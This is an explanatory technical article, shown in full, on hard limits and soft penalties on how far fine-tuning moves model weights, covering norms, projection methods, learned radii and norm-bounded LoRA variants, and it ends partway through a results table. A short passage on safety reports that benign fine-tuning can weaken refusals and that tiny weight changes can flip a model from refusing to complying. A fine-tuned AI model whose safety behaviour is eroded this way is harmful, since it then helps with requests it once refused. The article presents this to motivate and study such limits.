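# Hard limits and soft penalties on how far fine-tuning can move a model's parameters, and what each costs in usefulness

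## Fine-tuning and the distance a model moves from its starting weights

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the network's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. An image classifier has millions of them and a language model has billions. Developers can restrict how far fine-tuning moves the weights. A hard limit sets a maximum distance between the new weights and the old ones. A soft penalty allows any distance, but adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, and this term grows as the weights move further from their old values. Either restriction may make the model less useful for the new task, because it may keep the weights from reaching the values that suit that task best.

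The quantity that training minimises is the loss, a single number for how badly the model does on the training examples. Its gradient lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves each parameter the opposite way, in proportion to its slope:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the developer chooses. Training repeats this step many times, usually on a new small batch of examples each time.

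Gradient descent overshoots the minimum when the learning rate η is too large. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* shows this with a two-parameter loss, 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², which curves gently along x₁ (second derivative 0.2) and steeply along x₂ (second derivative 4). Each step multiplies x₂ by 1 − 4η, so x₂ gets closer to the minimum only if η is below 0.5, which is 2 divided by the steepest curvature. The same step multiplies x₁ by 1 − 0.2η, which is above 0.9 for any η in that range, so x₁ approaches the minimum slowly. At η = 0.45, both parameters come within 1% of their starting distance from the minimum after 49 steps. At 0.49 this takes 113 steps, and at 0.5 x₂ never gets any closer to the minimum.

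*Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a four-step procedure for image models. The developer trains a network on a large dataset, or downloads a trained one; copies every layer except the last, the output layer, which produces a score for each category; attaches a new output layer with random weights; and trains the whole network on the new data. In the book's example, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 10 million labelled images, learns to recognise hot dogs from 2,000 pictures. The copied weights are already good, so the developer gives them a small learning rate and gives the new layer one ten times larger. A small learning rate keeps weights near their starting values for a while, but it doesn't limit how far they can move with more training steps.

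### Measuring the update

The starting weights, θ0, are the model's parameters before fine-tuning. The update, δ, is the fine-tuned weights minus θ0. Within one layer, the weights usually form a matrix, and so does the update. A norm measures the size of the update as a single non-negative number, and the distance a model has moved is that number under a stated norm.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from one with rows (12, 0) and (0, 5) to one with rows (13, 2) and (2, 3). The update has rows (1, 2) and (2, −2). Four common norms give four different distances.

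| Norm | Definition | Distance for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of the squared entries | √(1 + 4 + 4 + 4) = √13 ≈ 3.61 |
| Spectral | greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector | 3 |
| Largest absolute entry | size of the biggest single change | 2 |
| Maximum absolute row sum (MARS) | largest total of absolute values along one row | max(1 + 2, 2 + 2) = 4 |

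The Frobenius norm treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its Euclidean length, which is why many papers call it "L2 distance". The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The update turns (1, −2) into (−3, 6), which is three times as long, and the perpendicular vector (2, 1) into (4, 2), which is twice as long. These are the largest and smallest stretch factors for this matrix, so its spectral norm is 3.

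The choice of norm determines which updates a limit allows. A second update, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), has size 3 under every norm in the table. A cap of 2.5 on the largest entry allows the first update and rejects the second, while a cap of 3.5 on the Frobenius norm does the reverse. The norms can differ much more in large matrices. If every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes by 0.001, the largest change is 0.001, but the Frobenius norm and the maximum row sum of the update are both 1. The spectral norm is also 1 if all the changes have the same sign, but only about 0.06 if the signs are random.

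A raw distance means little without the scale of the weights. *Reuse or Relearn* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, therefore divides the Frobenius norm of the update by that of the starting weights. The starting matrix above has norm 13, so the relative change is about 0.28, which would be large. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives typical figures for language models. A released stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moves the weights by a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of their norm. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, moves them by about a tenth, and a stretch of the original pretraining moves them by a third. A limit of 1% of the norm would not constrain the preference stage, but it would stop supervised fine-tuning at about a tenth of the distance it would otherwise move.

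A developer must also specify whether the limit applies to each layer or to the whole model. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) set a separate maximum distance for each layer of an image classifier. They found this more manageable than a single limit on all the weights, and it lets the developer allow some layers to move further than others. For example, a network trained on photographs and being adapted to paintings of the same objects might need most of its changes in the early layers. Under a whole-model limit, training determines how much each layer moves. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse when a paper gives only a radius. If each of a network's 100 layers can move a Frobenius distance of 1, the whole model can move at most √100 = 10. A whole-model limit of 10 allows the same total, but it also allows a single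 layer to move by 10 while the others stay fixed.

### Why anyone limits movement

The oldest reason to limit how far a model moves is overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit a few thousand examples so closely that it learns their quirks and then does worse on new ones. Gouk and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected loss on new data, in which one term grows with how far each layer is allowed to move and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. Pretraining largely fixes the other quantities in that term, so distance is the part that fine-tuning can control. The version of the bound for the MARS norm does not depend directly on the number of weights. The Frobenius version has extra factors that grow with the resolution of the network's internal feature maps, which is their theoretical argument for preferring MARS in image networks.

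Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about a real network. Their experiments are stronger evidence. On a dataset of pet photographs, they scaled the permitted distances up and down from the values they had tuned. Very small distances led to underfitting, where the model could not learn the task properly, and very large ones led to overfitting. The overfitting did little harm, probably because they stopped training early, which also limits how far the weights move.

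A second reason is forgetting, the loss of abilities or behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned language models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads specialised in mathematics or coding, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a described meal. Scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One nutrition model recognised 99.6% of queries that had nothing to do with food before fine-tuning, but only 10.7% afterwards. A nutrition model of this kind will answer "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. When meals were described in languages other than English, the three models replied in the right language 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards.

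Some of this forgetting looks like a new formatting habit crowding out everything else, rather than knowledge erased from the weights. On problems that also carried formatting rules, the mathematics models rose from 40.6% to 65.0% on the mathematics but fell from 50.1% to 21.3% on following the rules. These results show that forgetting is common and can be severe, but not that distance from the starting weights causes it. Many methods rely on the intuition that staying close to those weights preserves old abilities, and any test of that intuition depends on which abilities are checked. *CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for forgetting, notes that most earlier studies covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use. A limit may therefore seem to prevent forgetting because nobody measured the abilities that were lost.

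Developers of language models worry in particular that fine-tuning will weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. This can happen even when the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 harmless training examples sharply weakened refusals in open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while general abilities usually fell much less. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore has a reason to restrict the update even if every customer is honest.

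### Hard limits, penalties and two meanings of "ceiling"

A hard limit is a rule that no permitted set of weights may break, whatever the gain on the task. For a limit on distance, training must

minimise L(θ0 + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the update and r is the chosen radius. The permitted weights form a norm ball, the set of all weights within distance r of the start. A fixed penalty drops the rule and charges for distance instead:

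minimise L(θ0 + δ) + c‖δ‖²

with a coefficient c that stays constant throughout training. (Some penalties use the norm itself rather than its square.) Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, stress a difference between the two that is easy to miss. A constraint only has to be satisfied. Inside the ball a short update has no advantage over a longer one, and the task loss alone decides between them. The penalty keeps pulling the weights back towards θ0 however little they have moved, and the developer cannot generally read off from c where they will come to rest.

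Other soft methods vary the strength of the penalty. A barrier penalty grows without bound as the weights approach the limit from inside. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty coefficient that training raises when the weights exceed the limit and lowers when they are inside it.

A limit matters to the result only when it is active, meaning that the final weights are at the limit and relaxing it would improve the task loss. (Ramirez and colleagues use the wider textbook definition, which requires only that the weights be at the limit.) Limits on distance do become active in practice. When Gouk and colleagues trained networks on the pet photographs under hard limits, many of the layers finished exactly at their maximum distance. In networks trained with a penalty on the same norm, the layers did not cluster at a boundary.

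The usefulness lost to a limit is the drop in task performance compared with unrestricted fine-tuning. If performance is measured as the lowest training loss within reach, a limit can never improve it, because the permitted weights are a subset of the unrestricted ones and cannot contain a better minimum. A limit can improve performance on new examples, however, if the unrestricted model overfits.

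"Capability ceiling" can mean a cap on how far the weights move, which anyone who holds both sets of weights can check by subtraction, or a cap on what the model can do, such as a maximum score on a test of hacking skill. A cap on weight movement does not necessarily cap what the model can do. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the model's outputs. Small movements can also matter a great deal when behaviour depends on a threshold. If a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and the score for a given request is 0.01, lowering it by 0.02 makes the model comply. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour returned during training while the distance from the starting weights hardly changed.

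The limit can be placed directly on behaviour. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) aim to minimise the task loss while keeping any rise in the loss on a set of safety examples within a small tolerance ε. This condition does not bound how far the weights move. However, their training procedure does not enforce the condition as written. It re-expresses the weights in new coordinates and freezes the coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive, which again restricts the weights. A low loss on refusal examples is also only evidence of how the model answers similar requests, and does not limit what the model is able to do.

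### A one-parameter example

The difference between the methods is easiest to see on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Let the update δ be a single number that starts at 0, with task loss

L(δ) = ½(δ − 3)²

and a limit of |δ| ≤ 1. With only one number, all four norms reduce to the absolute value, so the choice between them drops out.

Without the limit, the loss starts at 4.5, its slope at any point is δ − 3, and its curvature is 1, so gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2. At η = 0.5, each step covers half of the remaining distance to 3.

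| Step | δ | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 2.813 | 0.018 |

Without restrictions, the best update is δ = 3, where the loss is 0. A step size of η = 1 reaches it in one step, while at η = 2 the update alternates between 0 and 6 forever.

A limit of 3 would be just large enough to allow this answer, so it would not raise the final loss. The limit of 1 excludes it, and at η = 0.5 unrestricted training exceeds that limit after one step. Any method that keeps δ within the limit of 1 therefore cannot reduce the loss all the way from 4.5 to 0.

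## Projection onto a norm ball

The most direct way to enforce a hard limit is to let training take an ordinary step and then, if the weights have left the norm ball, replace them with the nearest weights inside it. This replacement is called projection. For a limit of r on the Frobenius norm, each training step has three parts:

1. Update the weights as usual, which gives a provisional update δ̂.
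2. Measure its distance, ‖δ̂‖.
3. Divide δ̂ by max(1, ‖δ̂‖/r) and add the result to the starting weights:

θ = θ0 + δ̂ / max(1, ‖δ̂‖/r)

If the distance is at most r, the divisor is 1 and the provisional weights stay the same. If the distance is 2r, the divisor is 2, which halves the update and puts the weights on the surface of the ball.

In the one-parameter example, with a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves δ from 0 to 1.5. The divisor is 1.5, so projection reduces δ to 1. The slope there is −2, so the second step moves δ to 2, and projection brings it back to 1. Every later step does the same. Training ends at δ = 1 with a loss of 2, the lowest loss the limit allows.

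The limit holds after every step, whichever optimiser the developer uses and whenever they stop training. Projection adds little computation, but it requires keeping a copy of the starting weights in memory.

### Projections for other norms

Each norm has its own projection. For a limit on the largest absolute entry, projection clamps the update, so any entry above r becomes r and any entry below −r becomes −r. For the spectral norm, projection caps every stretch factor of the update at r. Finding those factors requires a singular value decomposition, which takes a fairly large amount of computation.

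Limiting the MARS norm to r limits the total absolute change in each row to r, so each row can be projected separately. If a row exceeds the limit, the exact projection reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, with the amount chosen to bring the row's total down to r. Gouk and colleagues note that fast algorithms for this exist, but that they work sequentially and so are poorly suited to graphics processors. Their own method divides each row by max(1, row total/r). The result is as close to the original row as any permitted row when measured by the sum of absolute differences, but it is not the closest in Euclidean distance.

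The table applies a limit of 1.5 to the update from the previous section, with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2).

| Norm and method | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius, rescaling | (0.42, 0.83) | (0.83, −0.83) |
| Spectral, capped stretch factors | (0.90, 1.20) | (1.20, −0.90) |
| Largest absolute entry, clamp | (1, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| MARS, exact | (0.25, 1.25) | (0.75, −0.75) |
| MARS, each row rescaled | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, −0.75) |
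| MARS, whole matrix rescaled | (0.38, 0.75) | (0.75, −0.75) |

The last line uses the MARS formula from *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023). The formula divides the whole matrix by the factor required to bring the worst row within the limit, so the first row ends with a total of 1.125 although the limit is 1.5. Two models can therefore be trained under different restrictions even if their papers both report "MARS projection" with the same radius.

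### The generalisation bound

Written out for the MARS norm, the bound that Gouk and colleagues proved on the loss on new data is that, with probability at least 1 − p,

expected loss ≤ training loss + (4cρC√(ln 2d) / √m) · Σⱼ(Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · Πⱼ(2Bⱼ) + 3√(ln(2/p) / 2m)

The sum and the product run over the layers. Dⱼ is the radius for layer j, and Bⱼ is an upper limit on the MARS norm of that layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. There are m training examples and c categories. Each input consists of d numbers, none larger than C in absolute value. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is the maximum rate at which it can change with the network's outputs.

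Halving every radius halves the middle term, and quadrupling the number of examples halves both the middle and last terms. The bound holds for all networks within the radii at once, and projection guarantees that the final weights lie within them, so the bound applies even if training stopped early.

The middle term makes the bound too large to be useful. The loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. The product contains a factor of 2 for every layer, so in a 20-layer network with every Bⱼ equal to 1 it is about a million. Gouk and colleagues also evaluated their bounds on a very small network, with one convolutional layer and one output layer, which they trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits. The MARS bound was orders of magnitude tighter than both the Frobenius bound and an earlier bound based on the spectral norm. All of them were still too loose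 even to help choose between models, so a developer can't use the theory to choose a radius.

### Training at the boundary

Training can continue to make progress after the weights reach the limit. Under a Frobenius limit, a step that points out of the ball has an outward part, directly away from the starting weights, and a sideways part, along the surface. Rescaling removes the outward part and keeps most of the sideways part, so the weights slide along the surface. They stop where the step points straight outward, because no small sideways movement would then lower the loss. Projection does not change steps that point inward.

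A second parameter is enough to show this. Let the update be (a, b), starting at (0, 0), with task loss

L(a, b) = ½(a − 3)² + 5(b − 1)²

and the limit √(a² + b²) ≤ 1. The loss starts at 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, projected training goes as follows.

| Step | Provisional update | Distance | After projection | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 1.00) | 1.04 | (0.29, 0.96) | 3.69 |
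| 2 | (0.56, 1.00) | 1.15 | (0.49, 0.87) | 3.24 |
| 3 | (0.74, 1.00) | 1.24 | (0.59, 0.80) | 3.09 |
| 4 | (0.83, 1.00) | 1.30 | (0.64, 0.77) | 3.05 |

The weights reach the surface of the ball at the first step, then move along it towards the point in the ball with the lowest loss, about (0.67, 0.74), where the loss is 3.05. Large outward steps slow this movement because rescaling the weights back to the surface also shrinks the sideways part of the step. If the outward part is as long as the radius, rescaling roughly halves the sideways part.

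Momentum can keep a parameter at the limit after the gradient has reversed. An optimiser with momentum moves the weights by a running total of recent gradients, such as v ← 0.9v + gradient, instead of the latest gradient alone. Projection changes the weights but not v. In the one-parameter example, the slope at the limit is −2 at every step, so v approaches −20. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step then moves δ from 1 to 11, and projection returns it to 1. Suppose that later batches reverse the slope to +2, so that moving δ inward would reduce the loss. The running total stays negative for another six steps, so δ leaves the limit only on the seventh.

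*AdamP* (2020) proves a related effect for weights whose scale doesn't affect the network's output, as can happen when a normalisation layer follows them. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so every step increases their norm, and momentum adds a further increase for each earlier step. This result is about distance from zero rather than from the starting weights, but in both cases the weights drift outward because momentum keeps applying old gradients after the weights have changed direction.

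Adam, one of the most common optimisers in deep learning, causes a different problem, because training with ordinary rescaling can settle at the wrong point. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) therefore defines projection for such methods with a weighted distance, under which the nearest permitted point is generally not the one that rescaling gives. Suppose the loss in the two-parameter example were ½(a − 3)² + ½(b − 1)². The best permitted point would be (0.95, 0.32), with a loss of 2.34. But once the slopes settle to constant values, Adam takes equal steps in a and b, however different those slopes are, so training ends at (0.71, 0.71), with a loss of 2.67.

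Correct weighting would not remove every difficulty, because Adam can fail to converge even without a limit. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) gives an example with only one parameter, where every weighting produces the same projection. It constructs an artificial sequence of linear losses on the interval from −4 to −2 for which projected AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, converges to −2, although −4 has the lowest average loss. Gouk and colleagues used Adam with projection in all their experiments, despite calling the combination "purely heuristic", and their projected networks were generally more accurate than their penalised ones. The limit holds with any optimiser, but Adam is not guaranteed to find the best weights inside it.

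### Shrinking a finished update

A developer could instead train without a limit and rescale the update once, at the end. In the one-parameter example, this gives the same result as projecting at every step, because rescaling 3 to a length of 1 gives 1. In the two-parameter example with the original loss, the results differ. Unrestricted training ends at (3, 1), which has length 3.16. Rescaling that to length 1 gives (0.95, 0.32), with a loss of 4.44, while projecting at every step gives (0.67, 0.74), with a loss of 3.05.

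Shrinking the unrestricted answer preserves its proportions, so the result still moves three times as far in a as in b. Those proportions are wrong when distance is limited. The loss curves ten times as sharply in b, so the first part of a movement in b reduces the loss more than the same movement in a. Projecting at every step lets training find the right proportions. The two methods would give the same answer if the loss curved equally in every direction.

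However, shrinking adds no computation to training, and the developer can try many radii on one finished model. WiSE-FT, which *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) uses as a baseline for models that answer questions about images, shrinks the update by blending the starting and fine-tuned weights in a chosen proportion, which multiplies the update by a number between 0 and 1.

Blending works only if the models on the straight line between the two sets of weights also perform well. Tian, Dai and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on pairs of images and captions. Accuracy stayed high along the line for a CLIP vision transformer but dropped sharply for a CLIP ResNet50, an older convolutional design. They therefore projected the transformer once, after training, and the ResNet50 at every training step.

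### Choosing the radius

Gouk and colleagues used one radius for all the pretrained layers and another for the new output layer. An automatic search tried 20 combinations and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data held back from training. A radius that works well for one model may work poorly for another. When Tian, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet50 networks on the same photographs, the best fixed MARS radius was 64 for one and 16 for the other. The only major difference was how the networks had been pretrained.

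*Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that a MARS radius directly limits how much the outputs of a single linear layer can change. If the layer's weight matrix moves by at most r, then for a given input no output changes by more than r times the largest input value. But the inputs to later layers change as well, and multiplying these limits through a deep network soon gives a number too large to be useful.

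Searching for a separate radius for every layer is impractical. A standard vision transformer has 154 groups of parameters, so even two candidate values for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Two methods from 2023 instead learned the radii during training. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods build on their designs.

The earlier method, the Trainable Projected Gradient Method (TPGM), takes an ordinary step on the training data, then holds those weights fixed and adjusts the radii by gradient descent on validation data. A layer's radius grows if moving the layer further in its current direction would lower the validation loss, and shrinks otherwise. TPGM then projects each layer using its new radius. It adjusts the radii on validation data because a larger radius can almost always reduce the training loss, so little would keep the radii small if they were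 adjusted on the training data.

Fast Trainable Projection removes the separate validation step. It uses the gradient from each training batch, which training computes anyway, to evaluate how the previous batch moved the weights. It then applies the adjusted radii to the newest weights, which relies on radii changing little from one step to the next. All radii start at 10⁻⁸. A setting between 0 and 1 weakens the signal that shrinks them, and at 0 they can only grow.

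Both papers fine-tuned image classifiers on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 categories. They measured accuracy on new photographs (in distribution) and on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art (out of distribution). Each cell below gives the in-distribution accuracy, then the average out-of-distribution accuracy, in per cent.

| ResNet50 and training data | No limit | One fixed MARS radius | TPGM | Fast Trainable Projection |
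|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all photographs | 80.9 / 34.2 | 77.2 / 28.2 | 83.6 / 39.7 | 84.2 / 39.9 |
| CLIP, 10% of photographs | 57.4 / 19.1 | 52.5 / 16.3 | 73.2 / 30.4 | 72.9 / 29.8 |
| MoCo v3, all photographs | 82.0 / 34.5 | 81.9 / 36.5 | 82.7 / 36.9 | 82.2 / 37.6 |

MoCo v3 pretrains models on images without labels. Learned radii helped most when training data were scarce, which fits the idea that a limit prevents overfitting. TPGM also learned much smaller radii when given a tenth of the photographs. In both methods, the early layers, which detect general features such as edges, generally ended with smaller radii than the later ones. The results for a single fixed radius are weak evidence against Gouk and colleagues' method, because the TPGM paper tried only a few radii and presents the whole-matrix version of the projection.

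When TPGM projected the CLIP transformer once after training, it compared well with blending the starting and fine-tuned weights. Unrestricted fine-tuning on ImageNet gave an average accuracy of 79.6% on two ordinary test sets and 40.6% on three unusual ones. An equal blend gave 77.9% and 50.7%, while TPGM gave 79.8% and 48.6%. With an extra penalty that kept the radii small, TPGM reached 78.2% and 51.4%, better than the blend on both. A model trained with projection can also be blended with its starting weights. In the Fast Trainable Projection paper, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.2% to 82.6% but raised the average on four other test sets from 49.7% to 56.2%.

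The speed figures are less consistent. The TPGM paper reports that projecting at every step lengthened training by about 17%, from 29 hours to 34. The Fast Trainable Projection paper reports that TPGM took 1.07 seconds per step, 84% longer than the 0.58 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning, while the paper's own method took 0.68 seconds.

A developer who fixes the radius at 1 can promise in advance that no layer will move further than that. TPGM and Fast Trainable Projection instead learn whichever radii make the model perform best, so the developer finds out the distance only afterwards. Gouk and colleagues' bound also assumes radii that do not depend on the training examples, so it does not directly cover Fast Trainable Projection.

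By 2025, researchers had begun to alter the projection step. *MAPS* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, describes Selective Projection Decay, which pulls the weights back only at steps where a condition holds. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) uses no radius and instead changes the gradients when fitting the task conflicts with staying close to the starting weights.

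Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LARGO*, kept learned radii but combined them with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update. LARGO learns one number for each matrix, γa and γb, and sets the layer's weights to

W = W0 + AB · γaγb / (‖A‖₁‖B‖₁)

Because this formula has no max(1, ·), it rescales the update at every step. It lengthens an update that is shorter than the size set by the learned numbers, which a cap would leave unchanged. (One formula in the Fast Trainable Projection paper also omits the cap, though another includes it.) In the one-parameter example, a rule of this kind with a target size of 1 would turn δ = 0.5 into δ = 1.

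Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on DomainNet photographs. Average accuracy on the other kinds of image was 34.3% with LARGO, 30.3% with ordinary LoRA and 33.4% with unrestricted fine-tuning, although LARGO trained only 0.42 million parameters and unrestricted fine-tuning trained 22.5 million. On photographs, unrestricted fine-tuning scored 73.68%, but the paper gives LARGO's score as 72.92% in a table and 73.92% in the text, so it is unclear which method was more accurate. The team also fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. LARGO scored 65.3% on the original kind of question and 42.6% on five other sets, compared with 64.9% and 40.8% for LoRA. These gains are small, and the tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

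In the same DomainNet comparison, the two older methods did worse than unrestricted fine-tuning. TPGM scored 72.4% on photographs and 32.8% on the other images, and Fast Trainable Projection scored 70.0% and 28.5%. Their advantage in the 2023 tests evidently depended on the network, its pretraining or the tuning, so a developer who uses learned radii still has to compare them with unrestricted training on the model being fine-tuned.

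## Limits built into the form of the update

Projection lets a training step break the limit and then corrects the result. A developer can instead write the update in a form that stays within the limit whatever values its variables take during training. In the one-parameter example, the developer can set δ = tanh(u) and train u, because tanh(u) lies between −1 and 1 for every u. Expressing the weights through other, unrestricted variables and training those is called reparameterisation. Most such methods for large models build on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts the form of the update but not its size.

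### Low rank does not mean small

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write a layer's weights as the frozen starting matrix W0 plus a trained product:

W = W0 + (α/k) BA

The developer chooses the rank k, which is a small number, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts at zero, so the layer's weights start at W0. If W0 is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by k and A is k by 4,096. With k = 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers in this layer instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a saved update took 35 megabytes, while a full copy takes 350 gigabytes.

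The stretch factors of a matrix are formally called singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. The update from the earlier sections, with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2), has singular values 3 and 2, so its rank is 2. The closest matrix of rank 1 has rows (−0.6, 1.2) and (1.2, −2.4), and its spectral norm is still 3. Multiplying B by 1,000 makes a LoRA update 1,000 times as large without changing its rank. Conversely, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 0.001 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank but a spectral norm of only 0.001.

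Rank can still affect forgetting, although studies disagree about how much. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained a small language model on a mixture of arithmetic, translation and instructions in Hausa. Raising the rank from 4 to 512 reduced perplexity (lower means better text prediction) on the training mixture from 6.10 to 4.38, but increased it on wiki text from 13.62 to 15.53. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a simplified model that they could solve mathematically. Beyond a certain rank, the model learned the second task no better but kept forgetting more of the first as rank increased.

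Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank matters little when successive tasks are very different. In an image classifier, forgetting was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16, with margins of two to three points. Results at only three ranks are weak evidence that rank has no effect. Steele's theoretical bound on forgetting also grows with the squared norm of the update, which a limit on rank does not constrain.

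### NB-LoRA: a limit on every singular value

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, limit both the rank and the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the nuclear norm is their sum, so limits on the singular values can enforce a limit on any of these norms. Their method, NB-LoRA, writes the update as

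ΔW = 2BᵀSA, with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

Here A and B each have k rows, and S is a diagonal matrix containing one limit for each singular value. For a spectral-norm limit of r, every entry of S is r. For the other two norms, training determines how the total allowance is divided among the entries.

A and B must satisfy the condition on the right at every step, so training does not adjust them directly. It adjusts two unrestricted matrices of the same sizes, and the Cayley transformation turns these into A and B. The transformation stacks the unrestricted matrices into one tall matrix, splits that into a square block X and a remainder Y, and computes

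Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY

The transformation then returns (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹ stacked on −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹. The columns of the result are always perpendicular and have length 1, as required. If the layer has only one weight, X cancels out and Y is a single number v, so A = (1 − v²)/(1 + v²) and B = −2v/(1 + v²). The squares of A and B add up to 1 for every v.

The limit holds because 2ab is at most 1 when a² + b² = 1, so 2asb is at most s. A matrix version of this inequality gives the same bound for each singular value of ΔW.

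The proof also shows that NB-LoRA can reach every permitted update. Take an update with a singular value w under a limit s. NB-LoRA needs two numbers with a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = w/s, and these are

a = ½(√(1 + w/s) + √(1 − w/s)), b = ½(√(1 + w/s) − √(1 − w/s))

Both exist whenever w is at most s. For a singular value of 3 under a limit of 5, a² is 0.9 and b² is 0.1. The Cayley transformation cannot produce every matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 (it cannot produce −I, for example). However, changing the sign of the same row in A and B leaves ΔW unchanged, and Wang and colleagues prove that some choice of signs always gives a matrix that the transformation can produce.

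### DeLoRA's smaller reach

Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, enforce a limit by averaging k matrices of rank 1, each scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1:

ΔW = (λ/k) Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ / (‖bᵢ‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

The average has a norm of at most 1, so the update has a norm of at most λ. The full method also multiplies the update by the norm of the starting weights, so λ limits how far the weights can move relative to that norm. But by default, training also adjusts λ, which leaves the distance with no fixed maximum, although Bini and colleagues report that the weights did not diverge in practice.

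DeLoRA has to start from random vectors because its formula divides by their lengths. To make training begin at the original model, it subtracts the initial random update from W0. The weights' distance from the original is then the difference between two updates, each of length up to λ, so it can reach 2λ. A developer who wants to guarantee that the weights stay within a distance r of the original must fix λ at r/2.

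Wang and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. The permitted updates fill a disc of radius r around the starting weights, and NB-LoRA can reach all of it. DeLoRA can reach only a disc of radius r/2 with the starting weights on its edge. This smaller disc has a quarter of the area and excludes about half of the directions from the starting weights; which half depends on the random initial vectors. A larger fixed λ enlarges DeLoRA's disc, but the starting weights stay on its edge, so some permitted updates remain out of reach. DeLoRA can cover them all only if λ can increase far enough during training, and then the updates are no longer guaranteed to stay within r.

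This picture is exact only when k is 1. Many random terms are nearly perpendicular, so their average has a small norm and the starting weights would lie nearer the centre of the smaller disc. Averaging also makes the limit hard to approach, because the norm equals λ only if all k terms are the same matrix. With 128 perpendicular terms, the norm is λ/√128, about 9% of λ. This fits Wang and colleagues' measurements. With a guaranteed Frobenius limit of 10, DeLoRA's norm reached only about 2.5, while NB-LoRA's came close to the limit and its test accuracy was about 10% higher.

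DeLoRA with a learned λ did better than ordinary LoRA. Bini and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, to follow instructions. Its average score on four tests rose from 37.2% to 41.4% with DeLoRA and to 40.2% with LoRA. In image generation, LoRA's results worsened at four times its usual learning rate, but DeLoRA's did not.

### How well NB-LoRA learns and remembers

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics at learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.001. The table gives the accuracy of the spectral version of NB-LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at three of those rates.

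| Rank and method | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, LoRA | 52.8% | 58.3% | failed |
| 128, NB-LoRA | 57.7% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 16, LoRA | 43.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 16, NB-LoRA | 47.9% | 55.3% | 56.5% |

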